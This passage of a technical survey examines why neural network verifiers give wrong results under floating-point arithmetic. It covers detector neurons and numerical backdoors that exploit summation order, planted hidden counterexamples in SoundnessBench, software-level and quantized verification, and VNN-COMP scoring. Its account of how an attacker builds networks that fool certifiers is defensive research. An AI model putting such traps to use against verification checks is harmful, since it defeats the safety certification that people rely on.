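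Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Floating-Point Neural Network Verification with MILP*, modify the network instead of the search. They replace its floating-point operations with operations on intervals of real numbers, so that the new network allows every output the original can produce. They then give the new network an exact encoding as a mixed-integer problem, the form that MIPVerify uses. They report that their tool, FMIPVerify, is significantly better than MIPVerify at verifying floating-point ReLU networks. They presumably mean that it gives more correct results, not more proofs, because allowing more outputs cannot make a network's robustness easier to prove.

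The encoding accounts for rounding in the deployed network, but a mixed-integer solver also rounds. In the 2021 switch, the solver lost a 1 next to a weight of $2^{54}$. Error intervals would probably prevent that failure, because at this size they allow the neuron's input to be off by at least 8, so losing a 1 would no longer make the neuron look inactive. But they give no guarantee unless the solver's own arithmetic is rigorous. Jia and Rinard noted in 2021 that exact and conservative versions of such solvers existed but performed poorly, and that nobody had applied them to neural networks.

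JET, the tool in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming*, makes the solver rigorous but leaves the model of the network unchanged. It treats every neuron as a constraint between intervals and rounds outward on both CPUs and GPUs. It narrows the intervals forwards from the inputs and backwards from the property that a counterexample would have to satisfy. If this doesn't settle the problem, it tests midpoints and splits the region, as ReluVal does. In a preliminary test on nine problems, with a five-minute limit per problem, JET gave no wrong answers but settled only two problems, both by finding a counterexample. The developers suspect this is because JET breaks each weighted sum into many small constraints and because plain intervals don't capture how neurons depend on each other.

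Even if JET were faster, its proofs would apply only to the real-valued network, so FMIPVerify and JET cover different halves of the problem.

The Szeged group, which built the 2025 detectors, has announced verifiers aimed at them. In his slides of February 2026, Szász describes an algorithm that handles the dependence of floating-point sums on their order, and two tools that use it, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic. The names suggest that one propagates plain intervals and the other linear expressions. He claims that only this approach can bound the group's numerical backdoors. The slides give no running times or numbers of certified inputs, and no paper on the tools seems to have appeared by October 2026, although Szász wrote that one was in preparation. The claim is also doubtful in principle, because any interval verifier that adds $\gamma(n-1)\sum_i|x_i|$ to its bounds and checks for overflow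 will include the hidden values of these detectors. If the new algorithm has an advantage, it is more likely to be narrower bounds.

### Fixed safety margins

A certifier can't avoid this work by requiring the predicted class to win by some threshold $\tau$, such as 0.01, instead of by any positive amount. Such a threshold would usually be more than enough to cover rounding in an honestly trained 32-bit network, but an attacker can get around it by scaling the detector. If he multiplies all 514 terms by the same power of two, $c$, every rounding error scales with them, and the sum is $512c$ or 0 depending on the order of addition. He can therefore choose $c$ to make the difference exceed any $\tau$. Expressing the threshold as a percentage of the scores doesn't help either, because the detector can switch the network to a different set of scores.

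Some verifiers already contain a margin of this kind. MN-BaB, which combines bound propagation with splitting into cases, adds a small constant to allow for rounding, but Szász and colleagues' detectors still made it return wrong results.

The other common suggestion is to verify a slightly larger region, with radius $\epsilon + \eta$, and to claim robustness only for $\epsilon$. This might at first work against Jia and Rinard's network, because the violating inputs lie near the corner of the verified region. If the sum entering $u$ is $w \cdot x + c$, then moving from the corner of the larger region to the corner of the smaller one lowers it by $\eta \sum_i |w_i|$. The extra radius protects the claim if this drop is larger than the rounding error. But the attacker controls both the drop and the rounding error. With $\eta = 0.001$ and $\sum_i |w_i| = 1$, the drop is 0.001. If the attacker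 adds biases that bring the numbers inside the network to about 100,000, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 1/128 apart, and a single rounding error can exceed the drop. The larger region has no effect on a detector neuron, because the detector's terms don't depend on the input.

Murray gives a more general reason why adjusting the radius or the Lipschitz constant cannot work. Rounding can change a network's output by a fixed amount between two inputs that are arbitrarily close together, so no multiple of the distance between them is always large enough to cover the change. In his MNIST network with large biases, the possible error grew by about six orders of magnitude while accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, so an accuracy test would not have revealed that the old margin was now too small.

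A fixed margin still protects against accidental errors, as long as the numbers inside the network are reasonably small. If the network is untrusted, the certifier has to check that they are. It can do this by summing the absolute values of the terms in each neuron. Multiplying that sum by $\gamma(n-1)$ gives a margin that grows whenever the attacker makes the numbers larger.

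## Removing the gap by exact, bit-level or quantized computation

Bounding the rounding error of a deployed network makes the verifier answer "unknown" more often. A certifier can avoid this if the verifier analyses exactly the computation that the operator runs, because a detector neuron then has no difference to detect. To achieve this, the network can run in exact arithmetic, the verifier can follow the program's rounding bit by bit, or both can use numbers so coarse that small errors can be removed after each layer.

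### Exact arithmetic on both sides

Every floating-point number is a fraction whose denominator is a power of two, so a program that stores numbers as fractions can run a ReLU network without rounding. Exact solvers for mixed-integer problems work this way, and Jia and Rinard considered using one to fix complete verification. Such a solver would handle the 2021 switch correctly, because it computes $\omega + 1 - \omega = 1$ regardless of the order of operations.

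Jia and Rinard saw three obstacles to exact verification. Nobody had studied how long an exact solver would take on the huge number of operations in a neural network, and they expected it to be disappointingly slow. The steps that prepare the problem for the solver, such as MIPVerify's computation of bounds on each neuron, would also have to be exact, which no verifier had attempted. The obstacle that matters most to a certifier is that the solver's answer holds only for a network that itself runs in exact arithmetic, and they knew of no deep learning library that offered this.

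An exact verifier alone isn't enough, because it would rule out the value 0 for the detector with 512 ones from section 6, and a 32-bit machine could still produce it. (The Dafny certifier from section 5 has the same limitation.)

Running the network in exact arithmetic, too, would remove the gap, but the numbers need more bits with every layer. Suppose all inputs, weights and biases are multiples of $2^{-23}$. The first layer then produces multiples of $2^{-46}$, the second multiples of $2^{-69}$, and the tenth multiples of $2^{-253}$. Ordinary processors and graphics chips have no instructions for numbers that long, so software has to build each multiplication from many shorter ones.

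With exact fractions, neither the summation order nor the choice of convolution routine can affect the result. A submitted network could exploit the hardware or the compiler only through a fault, such as a bug in the library that handles the fractions. It could also contain numbers so long that the machine runs out of memory, but this would stop the network without changing its answer.

### Following the program bit by bit

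A verifier can also reproduce the rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, by Manino and colleagues, treats the network as a C program and checks it with general software verifiers. Converting the network to C fixes the order of summation, because the program's loops add the terms one after another.

A short main function encodes the property in the program. It declares input variables that may take any 32-bit value, restricts them to the region, runs the network, and calls an error function if the output violates the property. The verifier checks whether any input reaches that call. ESBMC, one of the tools tested, translates the program's operations into constraints and passes them to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints has a solution. A solution gives an input that reaches the error call.

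Such a verifier can find errors that don't exist in real arithmetic. For example, the SoftSign function, $x/(1+|x|)$, never decreases as $x$ grows, but its 32-bit version can. At $x = 15$ it equals 0.9375. At the third representable number above 15, about 15.0000029, the machine rounds the denominator up to about 16.0000038, and the result falls to about 0.93749994.

This kind of verifier could easily handle the detectors from section 4, because it adds their constants in the same order and format as the program. The rest of the network is harder to handle because multiplying two 32-bit floating-point numbers combines up to $24 \times 24 = 576$ pairs of binary digits before any rounding, and even a small image classifier performs many thousands of multiplications.

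### How far the software verifiers got

Manino and colleagues' benchmark NeuroCodeBench 2.0 contains 912 test programs, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. The property being checked holds in 450 of them and fails in 462. To get the correct answers, the researchers tried every 32-bit input for functions of one variable, built other programs so that the answer was known in advance, and took 331 from a competition for verifiers that reason about real-valued networks.

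The competition programs provided an accidental example of the implementation gap. Competition tools had found inputs that violated 208 properties. For two of these properties, none of the reported inputs still caused a violation in the C version, and Manino and colleagues dropped both. They had to trust the competition tools for the 125 "safe" labels, so these are less certain than the others.

Each verifier had 900 seconds of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory per program. Without added models of the C mathematics library, the 2024 version of ESBMC decided 162 of the 912 programs, all correctly. It found 76 safe and 86 unsafe, ran out of time on 539 and ran out of memory on 211. The successes were very unevenly distributed:

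| Programs | Number | Decided by ESBMC |
|---|---|---|
| Single layers with 2 to 10 inputs | 86 | 72 |
| Activation functions | 57 | 27 |
| Functions of the C mathematics library | 58 | 25 |
| Networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound | 108 | 16 |
| ReLU networks that encode logic problems | 96 | 16 |
| Networks that approximate a polynomial | 96 | 6 |
| Hopfield networks, which correct errors in a pattern | 80 | 0 |
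| Networks from the verification competition | 331 | 0 |

ESBMC decided 124 of the 201 programs that contain a single component, but only 38 of the 711 that contain a whole network. Proofs were also harder to find than counterexamples. Among the networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound, whose hidden layers have 4 to 24 neurons, everything ESBMC decided beyond a width of 4 was unsafe. A certifier needs a proof that no violation exists, and this method is far from being able to provide one for an MNIST classifier with 784 inputs.

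Rounding may not make verification harder in principle. In *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) prove that the problem is NP-complete for fixed-precision networks, both floating-point and fixed-point, as it is for exact rational numbers. Manino and colleagues, by contrast, mention indications that real-valued verifiers solve a fundamentally easier problem. A 2021 result also suggested that quantized networks were harder to verify, but Alsmann and colleagues attribute this to a richer language for stating the property, which robustness doesn't need. Their theorem concerns the worst case, so difficulty could still differ greatly in practice. Real-valued verifiers can use linear bounds that discard most of the detail, and Manino and colleagues plan to adapt these methods to floating-point programs.

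### Why some verdicts were wrong

Four of the eight tools returned wrong answers. CBMC decided the most programs correctly (371) but got 121 wrong. Pinaka got 82 wrong and UAutomizer got 12 wrong. All 215 of these errors were false alarms, in which the tool reported a violation that does not exist.

Many of CBMC's false alarms come from functions such as the exponential and the hyperbolic tangent. CBMC lacks the C library's code for these functions, so it usually treats them as able to return any number, or sometimes any number in a plausible range. It then finds a violation that depends on a value the real function never returns. This over-approximation is sound, but CBMC should answer "unknown" in such cases instead of "unsafe". When Manino and colleagues supplied the source code of one mathematics library, MUSL, CBMC's wrong answers fell from 121 to 25.

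Missing library functions can't be the only cause, because CBMC also raised 24 false alarms on ReLU networks that call none. Manino and colleagues ran some of the supposed counterexamples and found no violation, but they did not look for the fault inside CBMC.

PeSCo declared 34 programs safe, but 10 of them were unsafe, which is a serious error for a certifier. All 10 were ReLU networks that encode logic problems, and the paper does not explain these errors.

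ESBMC did not achieve a perfect score in every version. A programming error in a proof method for loops caused its 2022 version to declare 234 unsafe programs safe, and its 2023 version 210. The developers discovered the error only after the first edition of the benchmark appeared. The 2025 version decided 231 programs correctly but wrongly declared ten safe, and the 2026 version made no errors but decided only 114. The researchers all help to develop ESBMC, although they say they made no changes to it for the study.

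An attacker who knows of such a bug can build a network around it without relying on rounding. The attacker can also exploit a difference between how the C program is verified and how it runs. The C99 standard leaves the accuracy of basic arithmetic and library functions to the implementation. Some compilers fuse multiplications and additions by default, and a neuron can detect this (see section 6). If the network uses the hyperbolic tangent, two libraries may return values that differ in the last digits, and later layers can amplify the difference.

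The certifier can close these routes by requiring a specific compiler, compiler settings and mathematics library, then verifying against exactly those. This is realistic for the microcontrollers the conversion tools were written for. On a graphics chip, where vendor libraries determine the order of addition, a proof about the C program doesn't apply to the deployed network.

### Restoring exact results by quantization

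Quantization restricts a network's numbers to a coarse grid. Jia and Rinard suggest using the grid to remove rounding errors. Suppose every activation is a multiple of a step $s_0$ and every weight a multiple of a step $s_1$, so that $a_i = s_0 m_i$ and $w_i = s_1 n_i$ with whole numbers $m_i$ and $n_i$. A neuron's sum is then

$$y = \sum_i w_i a_i = s_0 s_1 \sum_i m_i n_i.$$

The exact result is always a multiple of $s_0 s_1$. (The bias has to be one too.) Let the machine compute $\hat y$ with an error of at most $E$. If $E$ is less than half the distance between neighbouring multiples, $y$ is the multiple closest to $\hat y$, and rounding $\hat y$ to the nearest multiple restores the exact result. The condition is

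$$s_0 s_1 > 2E.$$

With $s_0 = s_1 = 1/16$, the possible results are $1/256$ apart, or about 0.0039. If $E = 0.001$, then $2E = 0.002$ and the condition holds. For example, if the exact sum is $37/256 \approx 0.14453$, the machine may return anything from 0.14353 to 0.14553, and all of these values are closer to $37/256$ than to $36/256$ or $38/256$. With $E = 0.002$ the condition fails, because an error of that size can move the result past the midpoint between two neighboring possible results.

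The next layer needs activations that are multiples of $1/16$, so the network has to round a second time, to the coarser grid. It still needs the first rounding, because an exact sum of $8/256$ lies halfway between 0 and $1/16$, and a tiny error in $\hat y$ would decide whether it rounds up or down. If the network first restores $8/256$ exactly, a fixed rule for ties gives the same activation on every machine.

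$E$ has to hold for the network the attacker submits, even if that network is atypical. A detector neuron fits on the grid because $2^{24}$ is a multiple of $1/16$. But its sum can be wrong by 512, so it fails the condition by a wide margin when $E$ is calculated correctly. The certifier therefore has to calculate $E$ for every neuron, for example with the order-independent bound from section 6. For 512 inputs in 32-bit arithmetic, that bound stays below 0.001 as long as the absolute values of the terms add up to no more than about 32.

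For a direct sum of products, the grid allows much larger numbers than this. A 32-bit floating-point number can store every multiple of $1/256$ up to $2^{24}/256 = 65{,}536$. If the absolute values of the terms add up to no more than that, every partial sum is representable in any order, so the result is exact. With 8-bit weights and activations, $m_i$ and $n_i$ are at most 128 in size, so each product $m_i n_i$ is at most $2^{14}$ in size and a neuron can add 1,024 of them exactly. Methods like convolution by Fourier transform need the step that restores the exact value because their intermediate numbers do not lie on the grid.

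### What an attacker can still detect

Fixed-point arithmetic builds the grid into the number format. In the definition Alsmann and colleagues use, a format with $b$ bits, $f$ of them for the fraction, contains the numbers $n/2^f$ with $-2^{b-1} \le n < 2^{b-1}$. With $b = 8$ and $f = 4$, these run from $-8$ to 7.9375 in steps of $1/16$. Every operation rounds its exact result to the grid, then applies an overflow rule if the result is out of range. Adding two numbers on the grid needs no rounding, but the overflow rule can still make a sum depend on the order in which its terms are added.

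Many systems saturate, meaning that they replace a result that is too large with the largest number available. If that number is 7.9375, computing $7 + 7 - 7$ from left to right gives $7.9375 - 7 = 0.9375$, while subtracting first gives 7. An attacker could use this difference to detect the order of operations. If the format wraps around instead, as ordinary computer integers usually do, $7 + 7$ becomes $-2$, and $-2 - 7 = -9$ wraps to 7. The order then no longer matters, although a sum whose true value is out of range still comes out wrong.

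The result also depends on where the machine rounds. Suppose it adds four products of $3/4$ and $1/16$, each equal to $3/64$. A machine that rounds every product to the nearest multiple of $1/16$ gets $4/16$, while one that adds them in a wider register and rounds at the end gets $3/16$. The certifier has to include this choice in the verified computation, or a submitted network can be built to behave differently depending on it.

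Verification must also take place after quantization. With a step of $1/16$, a weight of 0.031 rounds to 0 and a weight of 0.032 rounds to 0.0625. The two weights are almost interchangeable in the original network, so an attacker could place weights on either side of the rounding threshold and make quantization the trigger. Alsmann and colleagues treat networks quantized after delivery as a separate case, in which the verifier receives both the original weights and the target arithmetic.

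If the certifier settles these details and checks that no sum overflows, compilers and libraries have very few ways to change the result, because integer addition gives the same answer on every chip that works correctly. Of these methods, this one best protects a network that must run fast on different machines.

### Verifiers for quantized and binarized networks

The verifier has to represent the deliberate rounding between layers. With $s_0 = 1/16$, this rounding can move each activation by up to $1/32$, hundreds of thousands of times more than the 32-bit rounding error of about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ on a number near 1. Bound propagation can cover this with an error interval for every neuron, but intervals this wide loosen the bounds. Avoiding this requires modelling each rounding step exactly, which brings back the heavy computation of complete verification.

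*Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) cites several tools for quantized networks. QVIP turns the verification of a quantized network into an integer linear program. QEBVerif bounds how much quantization changes the outputs, and a certifier could combine this bound with a proof about the original network. If a tool uses a solver that rounds, the solver can still return a wrong answer, as MIPVerify's did in 2021.

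Binarized networks are the extreme case of quantization, with only $-1$ and 1 allowed as weights and activations. The quantization step is 1 for both, so any error below 0.5 is harmless, and a 32-bit machine can add as many as $2^{24}$ such terms exactly. Jia and Rinard describe the existing verification methods for these networks as sound and complete. However, some binarized networks rescale each sum in floating point before taking its sign, and for these the certifier has to replace the rescaling with a comparison to a whole-number threshold.

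Rounding a trained image classifier to 8 bits usually lowers its accuracy only a little, and reducing it to single bits usually lowers it a good deal more. Certification also requires a network that resists small input changes and that the verifier can handle, so quantization's effects on these properties matter too. In 2021, Jia and Rinard considered the robust training and verification of quantized networks under-examined compared with that of real-valued networks.

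### Floating-point arithmetic in a proof assistant

In the methods so far, the certifier has to trust that the verifier describes the arithmetic correctly. In *TORCHLEAN*, George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) write this description in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant in which a small core program checks every proof. Their system, TorchLean, lets a user define a network once, as a graph of operations. Lean can then interpret that graph over real numbers, 32-bit numbers or intervals, so the verified network and the executed one have the same definition.

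TorchLean's model of 32-bit arithmetic, IEEE32Exec, specifies the result of each basic operation down to the bit, including infinities, NaNs and signed zeros. A second model describes an operation as an exact calculation followed by rounding, which is easier to reason about. George and colleagues prove that the two models agree as long as no overflow or NaN occurs.

| Claim | Status in TorchLean |
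|---|---|
| The two models of 32-bit arithmetic agree on finite results | proved |
| Intervals with 32-bit endpoints contain the real-valued result | proved for single operations |
| Translating a program into a graph preserves its meaning | proved for a restricted class of programs |
| The processor's 32-bit arithmetic matches the model | assumed |
| Routines on graphics chips match the operations they implement | assumed or tested |

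The guarantee in the second row applies to the real-valued network. Proving it for the deployed network also requires either using the system's theorems about accumulated rounding error or running the network in the modelled arithmetic.

Running the network in IEEE32Exec would remove most of the gap, because the software model determines every rounding instead of the chip's floating-point unit. But it is extremely slow. In one experiment, George and colleagues refined a small neural controller, a network that steers a physical system. This took about 0.015 seconds in Python and about 1,212 seconds in IEEE32Exec, roughly 80,000 times as long.

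TorchLean can also check bounds from an untrusted external verifier. On 30 MNIST problems, its own version of CROWN proved 6, while an external tool from the CROWN family produced bounds for 13. TorchLean counts the external bounds as its own results only after Lean has replayed them. In this test, the replay used the computer's ordinary floating-point numbers, which Lean's core cannot reason about. Unless the program also rounds outward, an attacker could in principle mislead the replay with the same kind of rounding error that misled CROWN in 2021.

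The theorems about graphics chips prove less than they may seem to. One states that FlashAttention, a fast way to compute a central operation of language models, equals the standard formula. In the simplified code that George and colleagues print, the fast version is defined as a call to the standard one, so Lean accepts the theorem immediately. They state clearly that the theorem doesn't cover the actual program on the chip, which processes the data in blocks and may add numbers in another order.

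For such programs, TorchLean records an explicit assumption that the chip's result agrees with the specified one, either bit for bit or within a tolerance. The choice is decisive for an untrusted network because a routine can stay within a small relative tolerance in every test on ordinary data and still add a detector neuron's terms in the order that triggers the neuron. Bit-for-bit agreement would rule this out, but only if it holds for the submitted network's own numbers, and a finite set of tests cannot establish that for every input.

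## Constructed networks as tests of verifiers, 2024–2026

Developers of verifiers can also use constructed networks to test them. If someone builds a network with a known input that violates a property, any verifier that returns "proved" for that property is wrong, and developers can detect the error without reading the verifier's code. Most ordinary test problems don't allow this check because nobody knows the right answer.

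### Why false proofs go unnoticed

The main public comparison of verifiers is VNN-COMP, a yearly competition in which the organisers run all the tools on the same problems. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), a tool gets 10 points for a correct "proved" or "violated", gets nothing for "unknown" or a timeout, and loses 150 points for an incorrect result. The organisers generally don't know the correct result in advance. When tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply a violating input, and if it can't, the "proved" result is accepted.

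A verifier therefore loses points for a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. In the 2023 competition, Marabou, a complete verifier, reported "proved" for every problem in a set about vision transformers, and no other participant could refute any of these results. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) report in *SoundnessBench* that the proofs were later found to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver. Such errors were hard to notice because the problem set's creators, who wanted difficult problems, had removed the images for which a standard attack found an adversarial example.

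The scoring also rewards "proved" verdicts that come without a proof. SobolBox samples inputs, searches near the most promising ones for extreme outputs, and reports "proved" if the outputs it has found satisfy the property. Its developer calls these verdicts unsound, though most of them may be true. In 2025, when the organisers accepted only exact counterexamples, they credited SobolBox with 1,122 proofs on the main set of benchmarks, more than the 1,074 of PyRAT, which does compute bounds. A tool that guesses "proved" gains points on average if fewer than one guess in 16 is refuted by a counterexample.

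*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller example from the next year's results. On 21 problems about image-generating networks, SobolBox received credit for nine proofs, one more than any other tool. Its score was negative only because two of its other answers were wrong.

### Training a network with a hidden counterexample

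Zhou and colleagues wanted problems with a planted counterexample that a quick adversarial search would not find. Many verifiers run such a search before they attempt a proof, and if it succeeds, the part that computes bounds never runs.

The construction starts with a random input $x_0$ and a random label $y$, one of two classes. Moving every value in $x_0$ up or down by 98% to 100% of $\epsilon$ gives a counterexample $x'$ next to a corner of the region. The network must return $y$ at $x_0$, the other class $y'$ at $x'$, and $y$ almost everywhere else in the region.

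Training minimises the sum of two penalties. The first makes $x'$ a counterexample. If $f_y$ and $f_{y'}$ are the scores of the two classes, it is

$$\max\{0,\ f_y(x') - f_{y'}(x') + \lambda\}, \quad \lambda = 0.01.$$

If the correct class leads by 0.3 at $x'$, the penalty is 0.31. Once the wrong class leads by 0.01, the penalty is 0 and training stops increasing the lead. A larger lead would make the counterexample easier for an attack to find.

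The second penalty comes from adversarial training. In each round, PGD searches every region for an input that the network misclassifies, and training corrects the error. These corrections conflict with the first penalty, and each one often undoes corrections from earlier rounds. Zhou and colleagues therefore train on the inputs found in the last 300 rounds together. They tested both ideas on four configurations with ten planted counterexamples each. No counterexample stayed hidden when training used only the newest inputs. Using 300 rounds kept between 5.8 and 10 hidden on average, but the average fell to 1.2 or less without the 0.01 margin penalty.

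After training, the researchers ran PGD from 1,000 starting points with 5,000 steps each, and AutoAttack, which combines several attacks. They discarded every counterexample that either search found. Of 260 planted counterexamples, 206 remained, spread over 26 networks with nine architectures. The networks are small, with 10 to 75 input values, because verifiers time out on larger ones without revealing any faults. The benchmark also contains 260 problems without a planted counterexample, so a developer can't assume that every "proved" result is wrong.

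The misclassified regions are tiny. In one network with $\epsilon = 0.5$, counterexamples were on average 0.00026 from the nearest correctly classified input.

### Which verifiers failed, and why

Zhou and colleagues tested α,β-CROWN, a descendant of CROWN that splits a problem into cases when its bounds are too loose, along with NeuralSAT, PyRAT and two versions of Marabou. The first two can split either on neurons or on the input region. All the false proofs were on three kinds of network:

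| Verifier | Average pooling (20 problems) | Tanh (18) | Vision transformer (20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on neurons | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on inputs | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on neurons | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on inputs | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 0 | not supported |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 0 | 10 | 19 |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | 0 | not supported |

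The errors on average pooling came from a bug in auto_LiRPA, the library that computes bounds for both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. An average-pooling layer replaces each window of neighbouring values with their mean. The library computed bounds as if each window started where the previous one ended, so it returned wrong bounds, without a warning, when windows overlapped.

A program that assumes windows don't overlap can compute bounds that are too narrow. Suppose a window of two inputs moves one step at a time across four inputs $a, b, c, d$, giving the outputs $(a+b)/2$, $(b+c)/2$ and $(c+d)/2$. The next neuron adds these to get $a/2 + b + c + d/2$. If each input can move by up to 0.1, the sum can move by up to 0.3. The program counts only $(a+b)/2$ and $(c+d)/2$, so it limits the movement to 0.2.

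The developers of auto_LiRPA fixed the mistake after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases. The mistake also showed a weakness in the usual practice of comparing verifiers with each other. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT agreed on false proofs because they shared the faulty code, so their agreement was not independent evidence that the proofs were correct.

The cause of Marabou's errors is still unknown. Its developers suspect a fault in how Marabou works with Gurobi's quadratic solver. The fault could be a programming mistake, a numerical problem in the solver, or both.

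Ordinary rounding is very unlikely to produce a false proof on these networks. In the notation of section 2, a bound-propagating verifier reports $m - s + r$ (the true margin, minus slack, plus its own rounding). Training aims for a margin of $-0.01$ at the counterexample, so $m$ is at most about $-0.01$ and a false proof requires

$$r > s + 0.01.$$

In Jia and Rinard's measurements, rounding typically changed the scores by about a millionth, which is ten thousand times smaller than a margin of $0.01$. A counterexample with a margin of $-0.01$ therefore violates the property both in the real-valued network and on practically any machine.

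Many programming errors are also too small for the benchmark to detect. Zhou and colleagues deliberately introduced errors into α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT by shrinking the input region and all intermediate bounds by a fixed percentage. On the four networks they used, the first false proof appeared only when they shrank the bounds by 26% to 50%, so a verifier whose bounds were all 20% too narrow would have passed.

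### The competitions of 2025 and 2026

The α,β-CROWN team, which shares members with the SoundnessBench team, proposed a version of that benchmark for VNN-COMP. The 2025 version used one convolutional ReLU network. Every problem had a counterexample, and the public description included this fact, so developers knew that "proved" was never the right answer. The 2026 version has 60 problems, only some with planted counterexamples. It uses two networks, one with residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output).

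Both competitions also included SAT ReLU, a benchmark whose correct answers are known from how it was built. Its creator generated 50 logical formulas that have a solution and 50 that don't, then encoded each as a ReLU network that violates its property exactly when the formula has a solution. The benchmark can therefore reveal false alarms as well as false proofs.

Both reports list using the known answers in scoring as an idea for future competitions, so in 2025 and 2026 a tool apparently lost points for a false proof only if some tool submitted a valid counterexample. SoundnessBench's counterexamples are designed to be hard to find, so a tool could have received 10 points for a false proof on that benchmark.

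The reports give the number of incorrect results for each tool over all the main benchmarks:

| Tool | 2025, exact counterexamples | 2025, tolerance of $10^{-6}$ | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | did not compete | did not compete | 955 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | did not compete | did not compete | 14 |
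| ACT | did not compete | did not compete | 10 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |

These counts include "violated" answers with a missing or invalid counterexample, so they are not counts of false proofs. Agate's developer attributes invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that writes them out. NeuralSAT's 94 errors could be false proofs or "violated" answers without a valid counterexample.

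In the two columns for 2025, the number of violations credited to each tool is the same with and without the tolerance, but with it the number of proofs falls by exactly as much as the number of errors rises. The 433 additional errors, 382 of them SobolBox's, were therefore all "proved" verdicts.

Kaulen and colleagues introduced the tolerance because the same counterexample could give different outputs on different hardware, which they had not noticed in earlier competitions. A real violation found on a tool's own machine could disappear when the organisers ran the network on theirs. But the tolerance can also make a correct proof count as wrong. If the smallest margin in a region is $5 \times 10^{-7}$, the property is true, yet a tolerance of $10^{-6}$ makes the input with that margin an accepted counterexample. So the 433 verdicts may include many correct ones.

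For 2026 the organisers separated exact counterexamples from near misses. The input must lie exactly in the region, and the organisers compute the output themselves with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks, on an ordinary processor. If the output violates the property exactly, other tools' proofs of that property count as wrong. If the output falls short of a violation by at most $10^{-4}$, the tool that found the counterexample still gets its 10 points, but other tools' proofs still count as correct, so two tools can receive full points for opposite answers to the same problem.

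### Which arithmetic a verdict refers to

The 2026 rules specify the arithmetic for checking a counterexample but not for a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference run uses rounded arithmetic, whereas many verification algorithms implicitly assume real numbers. They describe the new rule as a compromise that makes borderline cases reproducible but does not give a definition of validity that holds for every implementation.

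The detector neurons of section 4 would expose the inconsistency. Someone could submit a network that misbehaves when $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ is 0. If the reference run added those terms from left to right in 32-bit arithmetic, a verifier that correctly proved the property for the real-valued network would lose 150 points as soon as another tool submitted a violating image. If the network instead misbehaved only on graphics chips, the reference run would never show a violation, and the verifier would earn 10 points for the same answer.

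VNN-LIB, the language for stating properties, doesn't appear to specify rounding or summation order. Version 2.0, released in May 2026, has a formal grammar and strict typing, and supports nonlinear constraints and properties that involve several networks. Ladner and colleagues mention no rule for rounding or summation order among its changes. Even a declared number type would leave the summation order open.

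A certifier has to check each tool's own documentation to find out whether the tool is sound under floating-point arithmetic, and that documentation may change. In 2025, PyRAT's developers claimed floating-point soundness without qualification. In 2026, they claimed it only for CPUs, although they entered the tool in competition on a machine with a GPU.

### Comparing runs with bounds

A developer can also look for wrong bounds without knowing the right verdict. Kaijie Liu and Yulei Sui propose this in *Detecting Unsoundness in Neural Network Verifiers via Concrete-Abstract Consistency* (2026), and ACT, a verifier from Sui's group, includes such a check. The check runs the network on inputs sampled from the region and compares the resulting values with the verifier's bounds. If a value falls outside its bounds, the bounds are wrong for the arithmetic of that run, even if the final verdict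 is correct.

In the pooling example, the faulty program bounds the change in the sum by 0.2. If the four inputs vary independently and uniformly within 0.1 of their starting values, one random run in 48 exceeds this bound. A hundred random runs would miss the fault about 12% of the time, while a single run with all four inputs at their upper limits exposes it. Sampling works less well when the bounds have slack, because a fault can remove part of the slack and leave a bound that still contains every sampled value.

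For rounding traps, the result of the check depends on the arithmetic used in the concrete run. A detector neuron ignores the input, so if the machine produces the hidden value, the check fails on the first image. If the developer runs the network with the same precision and summation order as the verifier, the values agree and the check passes. In Jia and Rinard's network, the difference appears only at certain inputs near a corner, so random samples would probably miss it.

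ACT's ten incorrect results in 2026 don't show whether the check works, because they may be invalid counterexamples, which it isn't designed to find.

### How much a pass is worth

A verifier can pass SoundnessBench by rarely proving anything. PyRAT returned no false proofs on the average-pooling networks, but it also proved none of the ordinary problems on them, so this result is almost no evidence that its bounds are correct. A pass is stronger evidence when the verifier also proves many of the ordinary problems.

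Hidden counterexamples and rounding traps also test different parts of a verifier. The pooling mistake would not affect a detector network without overlapping pooling windows, and a verifier with correct pooling code can still miss a changed summation order. Detector networks would be a useful addition to a test suite, but the suite would have to specify the machine and software, because the right answer depends on them.

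Test results also apply only to the version tested. The NeuroCodeBench 2.0 results showed that some releases of ESBMC introduced new errors. Rerunning a suite after every change takes little effort, and it matters more as code becomes faster to write. The developers of Vibecheck, the verifier that took second place in 2026, created it with Claude Code in two months. The organisers credited it with 1,947 proofs and recorded no incorrect results, but for many of those proofs the only check was that no other tool had found a counterexample.

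Even a perfect score would be weak evidence that a verifier's result on an untrusted network is correct. If the 206 hidden counterexamples were independent random samples, passing all of them would show with 95% confidence that the verifier fails on fewer than about 1.4% of similar problems. They come from only 26 networks, so the evidence is weaker than that. More importantly, an attacker chooses which network to submit, and can run the same public tests, find a fault they miss, and build a network that exploits it.

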